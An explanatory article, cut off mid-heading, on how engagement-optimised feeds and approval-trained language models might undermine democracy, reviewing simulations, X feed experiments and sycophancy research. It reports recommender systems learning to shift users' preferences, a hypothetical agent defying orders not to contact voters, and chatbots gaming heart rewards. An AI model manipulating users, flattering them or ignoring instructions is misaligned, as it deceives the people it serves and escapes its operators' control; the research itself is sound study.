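# How Uncontrolled Machine Learning Systems Could Undermine Democracy and Shared Values

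## The claim and the terms needed to judge it

Machine learning is the branch of artificial intelligence (AI) in which software learns its behaviour from data or feedback instead of following rules written by a programmer. Such software ranks social media posts, answers questions, writes messages and helps public bodies make decisions. Since about 2019, some researchers and public bodies have argued that these systems could damage democratic processes and citizens' shared values even if nobody intends it. This differs from the more familiar worry that people with political aims will use machines for propaganda and election fraud.

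In this argument, "uncontrolled" describes a system whose learned behaviour nobody chose, or one that the people responsible cannot correct in time. Neither condition requires a conscious or hostile machine. In *If We Succeed* (2022), Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, traces the danger more generally to objectives that people supply and state badly.

### The argument in numbered form

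The argument has four premises and a conclusion.

1. A learning system pursues a measurable objective, meaning the quantity that its training increases, such as clicks, approval ratings or votes won.
2. That objective leaves out things that democracy needs.
3. Online, the system can affect what people see, believe and decide.
4. Correction comes too late, or from nobody who answers to the public.
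5. Democratic processes and shared values can therefore erode without anyone intending it.

Premise 1 is close to a definition. For premise 2, Russell argues that once a system moves from board games to the real world, its designers are very unlikely to specify its objective completely. Pournaras, Majumdar and colleagues (2026) add in *Democracy in the Era of Artificial Intelligence* that no established science settles which goal a society should optimise, and that data-driven methods favour what can be measured, so trust, solidarity and freedom may be left out. Such an omission matters only where the actions that raise the system's score also weaken what was left out. A thermostat's objective omits everything democracy needs, but this is harmless because warming a room doesn't change anyone's vote.

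The argument therefore depends heavily on premise 3, which can be true to different degrees. Software that orders posts plainly changes what people see. Changing what they believe is harder, and changing how they vote is probably harder still, so evidence that software changed what people saw does not by itself show that it changed an election.

Premise 4 distinguishes the argument from an ordinary complaint about a bad product. Companies and governments often notice that a measure doesn't work as intended and replace it. If they do this quickly, and voters can force them to, the argument fails even if the other premises hold. Because the conclusion uses the word "can", a plausible mechanism is enough to establish that damage is possible, but the size of the damage has to be measured.

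### How feedback shapes behaviour, and what autonomy adds

Learning from feedback is a loop. The system takes an action, such as showing a post. It receives a number, the reward, which might be 1 for a click and 0 for none. The training procedure then adjusts the system so that actions followed by high rewards become more likely. After many rounds the behaviour fits the reward closely, although no programmer wrote that behaviour down. In reinforcement learning, the branch of the field that formalises this loop, the system learns to maximise the expected value of

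r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

where r₀ is the reward now, r₁ is the reward one step later, and so on. The discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, fixes how much later rewards count. With γ at 0, only the next click matters.

An invented example shows why the later terms could matter for politics. Suppose that post A has a 30 per cent chance of a click and doesn't change the reader. Post B has a 20 per cent chance, but it angers readers, who then click on half of the similar posts that follow. Over ten posts, showing only A yields 3 clicks on average (10 × 0.3), while opening with B and following it with similar posts yields 4.7 (0.2 + 9 × 0.5). Training that counts only the next click therefore favours A, while training that gives all ten clicks nearly equal weight favours B, even if nothing in the code refers to anger or politics. B's effect on readers is a preference shift, which is a change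 in what a person wants or believes, caused by the system serving that person.

Autonomy is the degree to which a system chooses and carries out steps without a person approving each one. A ranking system, which decides what posts a user sees and in what order, has a narrow range of actions. A language model, the kind of learning system behind today's chatbots, writes the text itself. An agent, which is a language model with tools and a goal, can also browse, publish, read the replies and try again over many steps. Each wider range of actions adds ways to raise the score that the designers never considered. It also removes points at which a person would have checked the next step and refused it. Autonomy strengthens premise 3, because the system can affect more, and premise 4, because people have less time to step in.

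### Three texts from 2019

Three texts from 2019 contain most of the argument's parts. On 13 February, the Committee of Ministers of the Council of Europe, Europe's main intergovernmental human rights organisation, adopted the *Declaration on the manipulative capabilities of algorithmic processes*. The ministers wrote that optimisation at scale will "inevitably prioritise certain values over others" and so change the environment in which people get information and make decisions. They warned that algorithmic tools can influence emotions and thoughts, sometimes subliminally, and can give power to companies or public bodies that escape democratic oversight. These passages anticipate premises 2 and 3 and part of premise 4. But the ministers gave no measurements and conceded that the effects on people's ability to form their own opinions "remain underexplored".

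A month later Paul Christiano, a researcher on AI alignment (the problem of making AI systems pursue what people intend), published *What failure looks like*. It distinguishes goals that are easy to measure, such as reducing reported crime or persuading citizens, from goals that are harder to measure, such as preventing crime or helping citizens find out what is true. Christiano argued that machine learning speeds up the pursuit of whatever people can measure. In his political examples, police forces reduce complaints by suppressing them and hiding their own failures, and legislation designed to look helpful ends up weakening people's ability to perceive problems. The legislative example bears on premise 4 because citizens who cannot see a problem will not ask anyone to fix it. In a 2021 interview on the podcast AXRP, Christiano added that once automated systems do most of the work in the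 world, people lose the power to reverse the change because almost everything capable of acting opposes the reversal.

Carl Shulman, another AI researcher, replied to Christiano (2019) under the original post that such half-way outcomes would not last, because people with fairly well-aligned AI would use it to undo harms such as click-maximising manipulation, while people who had lost the power to undo them would soon lose nearly everything else. In the same exchange, Christiano wrote that his median expectation was that people solve the problem well enough to avoid catastrophe. The post therefore describes what failure would involve without forecasting that it is likely. Another reply, *Critiquing "What failure looks like"*, raises three objections without claiming that any is decisive. It also points out that the scenario depends on the gap between easily measured and other goals being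 much larger for machine learning than for people and institutions, which also pursue what is easy to measure.

Russell's book *Human Compatible* followed in October 2019 with an example from social media. Designers typically build feeds to maximize clicks. Russell argued that the software gets more clicks by changing users until their clicks become predictable, rather than just supplying what they already like, and that people with extreme political views are more predictable. He listed the resurgence of fascism among the consequences. He later made a milder claim in *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control*, that the effect "may be contributing to growing polarization and extremism".

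In an online forum question, *Is there evidence that recommender systems are changing users' preferences?*, zdgroff doubted even the milder version. zdgroff accepted that a sufficiently sophisticated system would behave as Russell described, but questioned whether existing systems do. Making people more predictable is difficult, so any gain from it might be too small to distinguish from random noise and from the gain of showing people what they already like. Introducing someone to a new video channel can also raise later clicks without changing what that person wants. Russell and zdgroff therefore agree that the incentive exists but disagree about its strength, which only data from real systems can settle.

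### Misuse, by-product and disobedience

Debate about AI and elections often fails to distinguish three cases that call for different remedies. Suppose a political party hires a firm to run an AI agent that writes to voters. In the first case, the campaign manager orders messages with a false polling date. This is misuse, because a person chose the harm and the system carried it out. In the second, the manager asks only for as many replies as possible, and the agent sends frightening messages because frightened people reply. Nobody chose to frighten voters, and the harm is a by-product of optimisation. In the third, the agent acts against instructions by writing to people who have asked to be left alone, even though the manager has forbidden it.

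Punishing the manager makes sense for misuse but does little about an agent that ignores the manager's orders. For that, the firm needs limits on what the agent can access and a reliable way to stop it. A better objective could fix the by-product. Researchers call a system misaligned when it pursues something other than what its designers or users intended. The term fits the agent both when it sends the frightening messages and when it sends the forbidden ones.

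A case can move from one category to another. If an analyst shows the manager that fear is driving the replies, and the manager leaves the setting alone, the harm is no longer unforeseen and the case becomes closer to misuse. Responsibility then depends on what each person knew and when they knew it.

The numbered argument needs only the by-product case. Innerarity (2024) gives that case priority in *Artificial Intelligence and Democracy*, a study for the United Nations agency UNESCO. He contends that attention to bots and election interference obscures the structural conditions behind them, and that much of the poor quality of public debate comes from the logic of digital environments. This diagnosis does not include an estimate of how much of the decline comes from deliberate distortion. The cases can also combine, as when a propagandist benefits from a feed that already favours outrage.

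### What democracy requires

"Undermining democracy" is too loose a charge to test. Five narrower requirements make it possible to say what a given system threatens.

Free formation of opinion means that people reach their views through reasons they can inspect and reject. The Council of Europe's ministers referred to a right to form opinions "independently of automated systems". Not all influence violates this right, since persuasion is a normal part of politics. The ministers asked governments to hold public debates on where permissible persuasion ends. They also listed some signs of manipulation: influence that works subliminally, exploits weaknesses or cognitive biases, or interferes with a person's ability to decide independently.

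Equal voice means that each citizen has one vote and a fair chance to be heard before votes are cast. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Heritage of Democratic Equity*, a 2022 lecture to European election officials, the philosopher David Leslie bases this on the equal moral worth of persons, which entitles everyone to take part as an equal.

Independent judgement concerns how citizens' opinions relate to one another, and it can fail even when each person feels entirely free. Condorcet's jury theorem of 1785 shows why independence matters. If 101 voters each have a 60 per cent chance of being right on a yes-or-no question, and they judge separately, the majority is right about 98 per cent of the time. If they all copy one adviser who is right 60 per cent of the time, the majority is also right only 60 per cent of the time. Elections involve conflicting interests as well as questions with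 right answers, so the theorem covers only part of what voting does.

Citizens also need shared facts and norms, meaning enough common information to argue about the same events and enough common rules to settle those arguments peacefully. The Council of Europe's ministers wanted voters to have comparable levels of information across the political spectrum, and warned of "political redlining", in which campaigns address only the people they are most likely to sway. Finally, answerable power means that decision-makers must explain their decisions to the people affected and can lose office over them.

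The table pairs each mechanism with the requirement it threatens most directly. Several mechanisms touch more than one.

| Mechanism | How harm could arise | Requirement most exposed |
|---|---|---|
| Feeds that learn from engagement, such as clicks, replies and time spent | Divisive posts gain reach | Shared facts and norms |
| Language models trained to win approval | Users hear their own views confirmed | Independent judgement |
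| Persuasion in conversation | Tailored arguments steer people towards an aim they cannot see | Free formation of opinion |
| AI swarms, or coordinated agents running many online personas | A few operators pass for a crowd | Equal voice |
| Automated systems that take public decisions | Officials cannot explain or reverse the result | Answerable power |
| Agents that act without permission | Nobody authorised the act | Answerable power |

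### Two senses of shared values

"Shared values" can mean procedural norms or substantive moral views. Procedural norms are the habits that keep political contests peaceful, such as accepting defeat, trying to tell the truth and tolerating opponents. Substantive moral views concern what is right on issues such as abortion, migration or the distribution of wealth. Democracies need wide agreement on procedural norms, but they exist partly to let people with different moral views live under common laws.

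A decline in the willingness to accept defeat therefore harms democracy whatever caused it. A change in moral opinion need not harm democracy, and the growth of support for women's suffrage strengthened it. Russell notes that people absorb preferences from those around them, and that culture and propaganda have long moulded preferences to suit existing power. A moral change therefore counts as damage only if it comes about in a faulty way, for example because people were steered without knowing it. The opposite fault is value lock-in, in which a society's values stop changing because the systems it relies on keep repeating those values back to it.

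In Leslie's account of a sound process, citizens keep making shared values together by offering one another reasons and answering for those reasons. This became necessary as religious authority weakened in early modern Europe and people could no longer take their common meanings as given. He worries that platforms now assemble audiences by computation, without any political choice by the people in them, and so displace the exchanges that build trust. He also cautions against "AI epochalism", the habit of treating the present as unique. Discrimination and inequality weakened democratic norms long before social media feeds existed, so anyone who attributes a decline to learning systems has to rule out older causes.

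### Freedom as non-domination

Republican political theory, which is unrelated to any party of that name, supports the demand for answerable power. On the more common liberal account, a person is free when nobody interferes with them. Republicans hold that a person is free only if they control any interference that could occur. On this view, a slave whose master is kind and never gives an order is still unfree, because the master could interfere at will. Republicans call this condition domination.

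Maas (2025), in *Freedom in the Digital Age*, applies the idea to AI systems in core public sectors such as healthcare and public administration. She distinguishes the "shapers" of a system, who develop and deploy it, from the "affected", who live with the results. She argues that three conditions together give the shapers arbitrary power over everyone else: they have more decision-making power, opaque technology leaves gaps in accountability, and wider social structures make it hard for the affected to contest the shapers' decisions.

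Her account changes which evidence is relevant. If a platform could tilt what voters see but has never done so, a republican would say that voters have already lost some freedom, and a liberal would disagree. Studies reporting weak effects on voters would undercut premise 3 but leave the republican complaint about premise 4 largely intact. The theory may apply too broadly, since newspapers, banks and electricity suppliers also hold power that their customers barely control. It needs some threshold of importance, which is perhaps why Maas concentrates on core sectors.

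Engineers call a system "uncontrolled" if its operators cannot correct it, but in republican theory a system is uncontrolled if the people subject to its operators' power cannot control that power. A company might be able to repair its feed within an hour while users and voters cannot make it do so. Maas therefore doubts that more explainable software or voluntary consultation would be enough, and argues that designers must also address the legal and economic structures around a system.

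## Feeds that learn from engagement

Most large social networks use ranking systems to build their users' feeds. Researchers can test premise 3 directly by changing people's feeds at random and then asking them what they believe. X (formerly Twitter) has published parts of its ranking code, so outsiders can describe its feed in some detail.

### From candidate posts to an ordered feed

The process begins with a pool of candidate posts. xAI's *X algorithm*, a set of notes on the code behind X's "For You" feed, lists two sources: accounts that the user follows and a search of posts from across the network. The search can bring in political posts from accounts that the user never chose to follow. Because the pool is large, a system may use a fast, rough model to discard most candidates before a slower, more accurate model evaluates the rest. X's *the algorithm*, an earlier release, describes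 this arrangement for X's notifications.

The accurate model estimates how likely the user is to like each post, reply to it, repost it or dwell on it, which means pausing to read. In the code that X released on 20 January 2026, this model takes its design from the language model Grok-1, according to PPC Land's *X's algorithm source code drops* (2026). The system then multiplies each estimated probability by a weight and adds up the results:

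score = w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + … + wₙpₙ

Here p₁ might be the probability of a like and p₂ the probability of a reply, while w₁ and w₂ are how much each response counts. The model learns the probabilities from data, but the company sets the weights. Social Media Today, a trade publication, lists several weights from X's documentation: 13.5 for a reply, 75 for a reply that the post's author engages with, and 10 for opening the conversation and staying at least two minutes.

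Accounts of the weights differ. *What Can We Learn From Twitter's Open Source Algorithm*, from CSMaP, a research centre at New York University, repeats an interpretation in which a like counts for half a retweet and a reply for 27 retweets. The second figure may be a mistake for 27 likes, since the reply weight of 13.5 is 27 times the like weight of 0.5. An undated blog post, *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, also gives a like a weight of 0.5, and gives each second of predicted dwell time 0.004, so 125 predicted seconds add as much to the score as a like predicted with certainty. It also describes five adjustments that the system makes after adding up the score.

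Suppose a user has a 20 per cent chance of liking a recipe and a 0.5 per cent chance of replying to it, but a 5 per cent chance of liking a taunt aimed at the other party and a 3 per cent chance of replying. With weights of 0.5 for a like and 13.5 for a reply, the recipe scores about 0.17 (0.5 × 0.2 + 13.5 × 0.005) and the taunt 0.43 (0.5 × 0.05 + 13.5 × 0.03). The feed therefore ranks the taunt higher, although the user is four times as likely to like the recipe. The formula has no term for tone, accuracy or the user's later regret, so a furious reply counts as much as a friendly one.

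The system sorts the posts by score, and the user's new likes, replies and pauses become training data for the next round of estimates. A person who answers one taunt in anger will probably see more taunts. The data don't show how the user would have responded to posts that the system left out.

Twitter, now X, first released its engagement formula in 2023. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter showed us its algorithm. What does it tell us?* calls this the first time a major platform had published how it calculates engagement, but points out that a score doesn't translate into a fixed amount of reach. Reach depends on how users and the system respond to each other, which only the company could measure. NYU's Center for Social Media and Politics (CSMaP) adds that the release left out key parameters, the trained models and the data. Outsiders can therefore tell roughly what the feed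 is designed to maximize, but they can't work out how it affects people.

### Why changing the user can pay

In the earlier example of posts A and B, angering readers increased engagement over ten posts. A second example shows that the gain depends on how many showings are counted. Suppose that moderate posts always get 0.5 clicks per showing. Outrage posts get 0.3 clicks per showing for the first three showings, because the user dislikes them, and 0.8 from the fourth showing on, because the user has changed by then.

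Over five showings, moderate posts earn 5 × 0.5 = 2.5 clicks, and outrage posts earn the same number, 3 × 0.3 + 2 × 0.8 = 2.5. Over ten showings, moderate posts earn 10 × 0.5 = 5 clicks, and outrage posts earn 3 × 0.3 + 7 × 0.8 = 6.5. The two calculations use the same posts and the same user, and differ only in how many showings they count.

The same result holds for a feed that never ends if later clicks are discounted by a factor γ per showing. A system that chooses outrage gets 0.2 fewer clicks at each of the first three showings and 0.3 more at every later one. The loss and the gain balance when 0.2(1 − γ³) = 0.3γ³, which means γ³ = 0.4 and γ is about 0.74. Training favours outrage when γ is above that value.

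These figures assume that the change lasts and that the user stays. If the angered user abandons the app after eight showings, outrage gets 4.9 clicks, slightly fewer than the 5.0 from ten moderate posts. The system must also show unpopular posts three times before its data indicate any benefit. With γ at 0, training ignores later clicks, so the system has no incentive to change the user's preferences. It may still change them if it shows three outrage posts by accident or while trying out unfamiliar material. The user will then prefer outrage, and the system will keep supplying it.

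### The incentive in simulated feeds

A system judged on how well it predicts clicks can raise its score by getting better at prediction or by making its users easier to predict. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, named any change that an algorithm causes in its own inputs "auto-induced distributional shift". In a news feed, people's interests may change, for example because seeing a false story makes it seem more accurate. The mix of users may also change if inflammatory articles attract people with extreme views and drive moderates away. This would make the average user more extreme even if nobody changed their mind.

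Krueger and his co-authors distinguished between whether an incentive exists and whether a system can find it. In one of their test problems, cooperating lowers the system's score by half a point now and raises it by a full point at the next step. A system trained on the current step alone should never cooperate, and ordinary training almost always produced that result. The researchers then added an outer loop, which trained many copies side by side and regularly replaced the worst fifth with duplicates of the best fifth. In large groups, the copies often learned to cooperate. The outer loop had selected for success over a longer period, even though each copy was still trained only on its score at the current step.

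They also built a toy news feed in which showing an article always increased interest in its topic, and users who liked what they saw came back more often. The outer loop made predictions more accurate, but it also made users' interests and the mix of users change faster. The simulation shows that a new training method can strengthen this effect while the stated objective stays the same. It cannot show that real feeds alter people, because the researchers built the changes into it. As a remedy, they proposed rotating the copies among separate environments so that none could benefit from its own earlier actions. This worked in the small test problems but not in the news feed.

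Kasirzadeh and Evans (2021), in *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, formally defined the political version of the worry. In their causal diagram, a recommendation affects the user's hidden opinions, the opinions affect later clicks, and the clicks produce reward. User tampering is learnable if the system can raise its reward along that path. The system exploits user tampering if, in some situation, it recommends something different from what it would have recommended after the same training in a world where recommendations did not affect users' opinions.

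Kasirzadeh and Evans simulated a feed with left-wing, centrist and right-wing sources that made 30 recommendations to each user. A strongly left-wing user began with a 40 per cent chance of clicking on a left-wing post and a 10 per cent chance for each of the other two kinds. They assumed that seeing posts from the opposing side makes people like their own side's posts more, as some field research on social media has found. They trained the system with Q-learning, a standard reinforcement learning method that estimates the long-run reward of each action. With left-wing users, the system spent roughly the first quarter of the session identifying their leanings. It then showed them mostly right-wing posts, which they rarely clicked on, and spent the second half showing them left-wing posts, which they now clicked on more often. It did the reverse with right-wing users. Centrists mostly got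 what they already liked, because polarising them would not have increased their clicks.

The gain was modest. A crude strategy of recommending at random for the first third of the session, then sticking with whichever source had done best, earned similar rewards. That fits zdgroff's suspicion that the benefit of changing people may be too small to stand out. But Kasirzadeh and Evans retrained their system several times, and it learned the polarising strategy each time. A small advantage was enough because their method is guaranteed to find the best strategy for a simple problem, given sufficient training. Commercial systems face far messier problems and have no such guarantee.

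In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) asked how a designer could remove a feed's incentive to shift users' preferences. Russell was a co-author, and the simulation follows his idea that predictable people are more profitable. Simulated users with certain preferences chose less randomly, so a feed gained by moving users towards those preferences. The researchers proposed that, before releasing a new feed, a company should train a model of its users on past behaviour, use it to forecast how their preferences would develop, and compare the forecast with changes that seem safe. As rough standards of safety, they suggested the user's original preferences and the preferences the user would develop if the feed showed posts at random.

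Training with the penalty weights three quantities equally: the engagement the feed actually gets, the value of the same posts according to the user's original preferences, and their value according to the preferences formed under a random feed. The table gives averages over 1,000 simulated users.

| Simulated feed | Engagement | Value by original preferences | Value by random-feed preferences |
|---|---|---|---|
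| Counts only the next choice | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Counts long-term engagement | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Counts long-term engagement, with penalty | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

The feed trained on long-term engagement got the most engagement, by showing posts that the same users would at first have considered worthless. The feed trained on short-term engagement also shifted users' preferences, though less. Penalizing such shifts largely prevented them. Carroll and colleagues describe the resulting engagement as slightly lower, but it fell from 7.49 to 5.28, a 30 per cent drop that a company dependent on engagement would not consider slight.

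The remedy also requires someone to decide which changes are acceptable. A random feed is a poor approximation of life without feeds, and penalizing departures from it would also penalize the change in a user who was persuaded by a good argument. The researchers accept this drawback for the sake of caution. They also say that they designed the simulation so that the incentive would take effect, and that it might not do so in real settings.

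### How far ahead deployed feeds plan

Some companies train feeds on more than the next click. Carroll and colleagues wrote in 2022 that most feeds had traditionally aimed for short-term engagement, but that long-term engagement was a growing target, with notable work at YouTube and Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram. Kasirzadeh and Evans also report that Facebook had begun to integrate reinforcement learning into its platform. Neither group claims to have found a commercial feed changing people's politics to raise later clicks. Carroll and colleagues wrote that nobody had yet measured how much manipulative influence occurs in practice.

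X's published formula scores a post only on the user's response to that post. Even the heavily weighted term for a reply that the author answers covers only that conversation. No term represents how the post will change what the user clicks on next month, so the formula alone gives the system no reason to accept three poor showings to get seven good ones later.

If a company's engineers run two versions of a feed for several weeks and keep the one that people use more, they act as an outer loop of the kind that Krueger and colleagues studied. They could unintentionally select weights that increase use by changing users, even if the code does no forward planning. No one outside the companies knows whether this has happened. For democracy, it may not matter much whether a feed changes opinions by design or by accident. Experiments on real users can detect such changes without showing whether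 the system planned them.

### Switching a feed on and off

In the largest early experiments, conducted during the 2020 US election, academics working with Meta replaced the ranked feeds of some Facebook and Instagram users with chronological ones, which show the newest posts first. These users saw substantially different political content and engaged less with the platforms, but the researchers detected no change in their polarisation or political attitudes. Other Meta studies found that posts from like-minded sources were common on the platforms but had no detectable effect on attitudes.

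These null results puzzled Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026). In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, they point out that switching a ranking system off might not reveal what it had done when users first encountered it. In 2023 X let users choose between a ranked and a chronological feed, so the researchers could test the effects of switching the ranking on and off without the company's help. They recruited active US users through the polling firm YouGov, recorded which feed each person already used, and paid them to stay on a randomly assigned feed for about seven weeks between July and September. Of the 4,965 who completed the final survey, 1,206 had started on the chronological feed and 3,759 on the ranked one.

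The researchers compared people who had to switch feeds with people who began on the same feed and stayed there. The table shows the difference in percentage points, with 95 per cent confidence intervals in brackets. These intervals are the ranges of effects reasonably compatible with the data.

| Outcome | Ranking switched on | Ranking switched off |
|---|---|---|
| Prioritises issues that Republicans stress, such as immigration and crime | +4.7 (0.7 to 8.7) | +0.9, not significant |
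| Considers the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable | +5.5 (0.8 to 10.2) | −1.0, not significant |
| Has an unfavourable view of Ukraine's President Zelensky | +7.4 (1.8 to 13.0) | −0.8, not significant |
| Follows at least one conservative account | +3.7 (0.5 to 7.0) | +0.2, not significant |

Gauthier and colleagues also combined all the questions on policy and current events into one index. Switching the ranking on moved the index in a conservative direction by 0.12 standard deviations, with an interval from 0.04 to 0.21. A standard deviation measures how far people typically differ from the average, so this shift is small, though not negligible for seven weeks of ordinary use. The lower ends of the intervals are close to zero, so the true effects could be much smaller than the central estimates. Switching the ranking off had no detectable effect, and a lack of data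 is unlikely to explain this because that comparison included three times as many people.

Neither switch changed which party people identified with or their affective polarisation (dislike of the opposing party's supporters). Opinions about an ongoing war or investigation may be easier to change than party loyalty. The changes in opinion appeared mainly among Republicans and independents and hardly at all among Democrats, but the sample was too small to compare the groups reliably.

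Several hundred participants agreed to run a browser extension that recorded the first 100 posts in both the ranked and chronological versions of their feeds. Ranking raised the share of conservative posts by 2.9 percentage points and that of liberal posts by 1.0. It made posts from news organisations 58 per cent less common and posts from political activists 27 per cent more common. Posts in the ranked feed averaged about 13,200 likes, compared with 2,800 in the chronological one. For citizens who need shared facts, the drop in news posts may matter more than the slight conservative tilt. The experiment did not test whether participants became less well informed.

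The study also doesn't establish where the tilt came from. A system optimised for replies and reading time might favour conservative activists simply because they draw more of both, or someone at the company could have chosen the tilt deliberately. Earlier research had found that Twitter's ranking already favoured right-wing posts years before Elon Musk bought the company in 2022, so his ownership cannot be the whole explanation. Gauthier and colleagues still caution that their results depend on the platform, the period and the owner's preferences.

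### Why switching off may change nothing

Gauthier and colleagues think the accounts people follow explain the difference between the two switches. A ranked feed shows a user posts from strangers, including political activists, and the user follows some of them. If the user later returns to a chronological feed, those activists still appear in it, because it shows posts from followed accounts.

The researchers tested parts of this explanation with 2,387 participants who let them see which accounts they followed. Switching the ranking on increased the following of conservative activists by 0.18 standard deviations (interval 0.05 to 0.32) but had no significant effect on the following of liberal accounts or news outlets. Switching it off did not lead people to unfollow the accounts they already followed. The researchers also examined participants' chronological feeds at the end of the study.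 The share of posts from conservative accounts was 9.0 percentage points higher (interval 2.6 to 15.5) among people newly exposed to ranking than among people who had stayed on the chronological feed throughout.

This would also explain the Meta results. By 2020 the participants had used ranked feeds for years and had already followed accounts, joined groups and befriended people that the system suggested. Replacing the ranking for a few months changed the order of posts and removed some posts from strangers, but left those connections in place. Experiments that remove people from a platform altogether also fit this explanation, because participants lose the accounts they follow as well as the ranking. When researchers paid people to leave Facebook in 2018, their political polarisation fell. A similar experiment in 2020 reduced participants' reported votes for Trump relative to his opponent,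 although the result missed the significance threshold the researchers had set in advance.

Gauthier and colleagues assigned feeds at random, but participants chose whom to follow, so the study doesn't prove that the newly followed accounts changed anyone's opinions. Posts from strangers might have changed opinions directly, and the new follows might have had no effect. A more direct test would switch off the ranking and also remove the accounts it had led users to follow.

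People who had chosen the chronological feed over the default may also differ from everyone else. They were slightly older, better educated and more interested in hard news. The results held when the researchers reweighted the data to even out the demographic differences, but reweighting could not adjust for traits they had not measured, such as a strong wish to control one's own feed. If such people react unusually strongly to ranking, switching it on would have a smaller effect on the three-quarters of users who start on the default. Differences between platforms could also explain part of the gap, since X attracts more political discussion than Facebook or Instagram.

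### Moving hostile posts up or down

Ranked and chronological feeds differ in many ways, including how much politics, news and entertainment they show. Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024), in *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes*, changed only how much hostile political content participants saw. They used a language model to check political posts for eight attitudes, such as hatred of the other party, support for undemocratic practices and opposition to cooperation between parties. A post counted as hostile if it expressed at least four. By this measure, about a tenth of what participants saw on X was hostile before the experiment began.

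The 1,256 participants, all Democrats or Republicans, installed a browser extension that rearranged the ranked feed as it loaded. The study ran for ten days during the 2024 US election campaign, with three days of ordinary use followed by seven days of changed feeds. In one experiment, with 727 people, the extension moved hostile posts far down the feed, which cut exposure to them by 91 per cent compared with a control group. In the other, with 529 people, it inserted extra hostile posts that agreed with the participant's politics, which raised exposure by 23 per cent.

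Participants rated their feelings towards the opposing party on a scale from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm). Those who saw less hostility ended up 2.11 degrees warmer than their control group (interval 0.15 to 4.06), and those who saw more ended up 2.48 degrees colder than theirs (interval 0.17 to 4.79). Piccardi and colleagues compare these changes to roughly three years of the long-run rise in American partisan dislike. They took the last measurement the day after the study ended, so the comparison doesn't show that the effect lasts. Short surveys inside the feed also found changes in anger and sadness, but these were no longer detectable in the final survey.

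The result shows that the order of posts in a feed can change affective polarisation, even though switching on X's whole ranking system had not changed it. The two findings are compatible because seven days with almost no hostile posts is a larger and more precise change than switching between two existing feeds, which adds entertainment as well as posts from activists. Piccardi and colleagues did not compare X's feed with an unranked one, so we can't tell from their experiment how much hostility the ranking adds.

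Political posts attracted more engagement than other posts, so a system optimised for clicks would tend to show more politics. But hostile political posts did no better than moderate ones. A feed that follows engagement may therefore favour politics in general, and hostility only because it comes along with politics. This is a weaker effect than the worked example assumes, where outrage eventually gets 0.8 clicks against 0.5, although a ten-day study is unlikely to detect a gain that appears only after users have changed.

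Removing most of the hostile posts also caused no significant drop in visits, likes, reposts or time spent on X. If this held over longer periods, a company could reduce hostility at little cost, and premise 4 would look weaker. But the study was too small to rule out modest losses. In the group with more hostile posts, the repost rate was about twice that of its control group (1.07 per cent against 0.52), and even this difference was not statistically significant. A platform with hundreds of millions of users would notice differences far too small for this study to detect.

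### What changing one feed at a time leaves out

All of these experiments changed the feeds of scattered individuals and left everyone else's unchanged, so they couldn't detect a change that reached both groups. Suppose a ranking system rewards insults, and politicians respond by insulting one another more. Their insults also reach people through television, conversation and chronological feeds. An experimenter who switches the ranking off for half the participants will find the two halves equally angry and report no effect, although the ranking has made both angrier.

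The effect on the country can also be smaller than the effect on the individual. For example, a conservative tilt might persuade a few users while provoking liberals elsewhere to campaign harder. Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024) acknowledge in *Reranking Social Media Feeds*, a guide to running such experiments, that browser extensions are unsuited to studies that must change the feeds of whole groups of people together. Extensions also work on posts that the platform has already selected, so a researcher can reorder a feed of mostly popular posts but cannot easily find out what would happen if the platform drew on a different pool.

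Seven weeks, though long for an experiment, is also a short time in which to form political views. In the worked example, someone who stopped counting after five showings would conclude that moderate and outrage posts were equally profitable. A short study could miss a slow shift in preferences in the same way, and a quick shift might fade soon after the study ended. Nearly all participants had also used social media for years beforehand, and changing their current feeds can't return them to the opinions they would have had without it.

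The results come from active American users of one network in 2023 and 2024, and from Facebook and Instagram users in 2020. They mostly concern opinions reported in surveys, and a change of 0.12 standard deviations in an opinion index does not correspond to a fixed change in votes. To measure the effect on a whole electorate, researchers would need to change the feeds of entire communities at once and follow them for years, which would require a platform's cooperation or a law that compelled it.

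## Language models trained to win approval

A ranking system can only select from existing posts, whereas a language model writes its own answers. Training a language model for approval can therefore change the claims people read as well as their order. A flattering answer can earn a good rating immediately, sooner than outrage was rewarded in the worked examples about feeds, so a model can learn to flatter without planning far ahead.

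### How ratings become behaviour

A language model first learns to predict the next word in a huge collection of text. Its developers then tune it to give better answers. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the company does this for ChatGPT. Staff train the model on examples of ideal answers, then use reinforcement learning, which scores each answer the model writes using several reward signals. The signals cover things such as accuracy, safety and whether users like the answer, and OpenAI decides how much each one counts.

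Nobody could rate every answer by hand, so developers often train a second model, called a reward model, to predict people's ratings. If people compare answers in pairs, a common method gives each answer a score r that satisfies

probability that a person prefers A to B = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

Two answers with equal scores each win half the time, and an answer that leads by one point wins about 73 per cent of the time. The language model then learns to write answers with high scores. Accuracy raises an answer's score only if the raters can recognise it and care about it.

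Companies have traditionally paid trained annotators to do the rating, but users' reactions are free and plentiful. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues at Meta (2025) trained a reward model to predict whether a user would put a heart on an answer. They combined it with existing reward models for helpfulness and safety, which had weights of 0.7 and 0.3, and tried weights of 0, 0.1 and 0.3 for hearts. In a live test on Meta's chatbot, a weight of 0.1 brought 9.7 per cent more hearts than a weight of 0, and a weight of 0.3 brought 28 per cent more. Only about one message in a thousand gets a heart, so even the larger increase is tiny in absolute terms.

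The most visible change was a more cheerful tone. Scores for helpfulness and safety fell, and helpfulness fell further as the weight on hearts rose. When the researchers gave hearts too much weight, the model began ending its answers with "Bye! Sending Love!". Users often give a heart when they end a conversation, so training for hearts rewarded goodbyes. The reward model also gave low scores to some justified refusals, because users rarely like a refusal. Han and colleagues relied on the safety score to counteract this.

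### When a false answer wins

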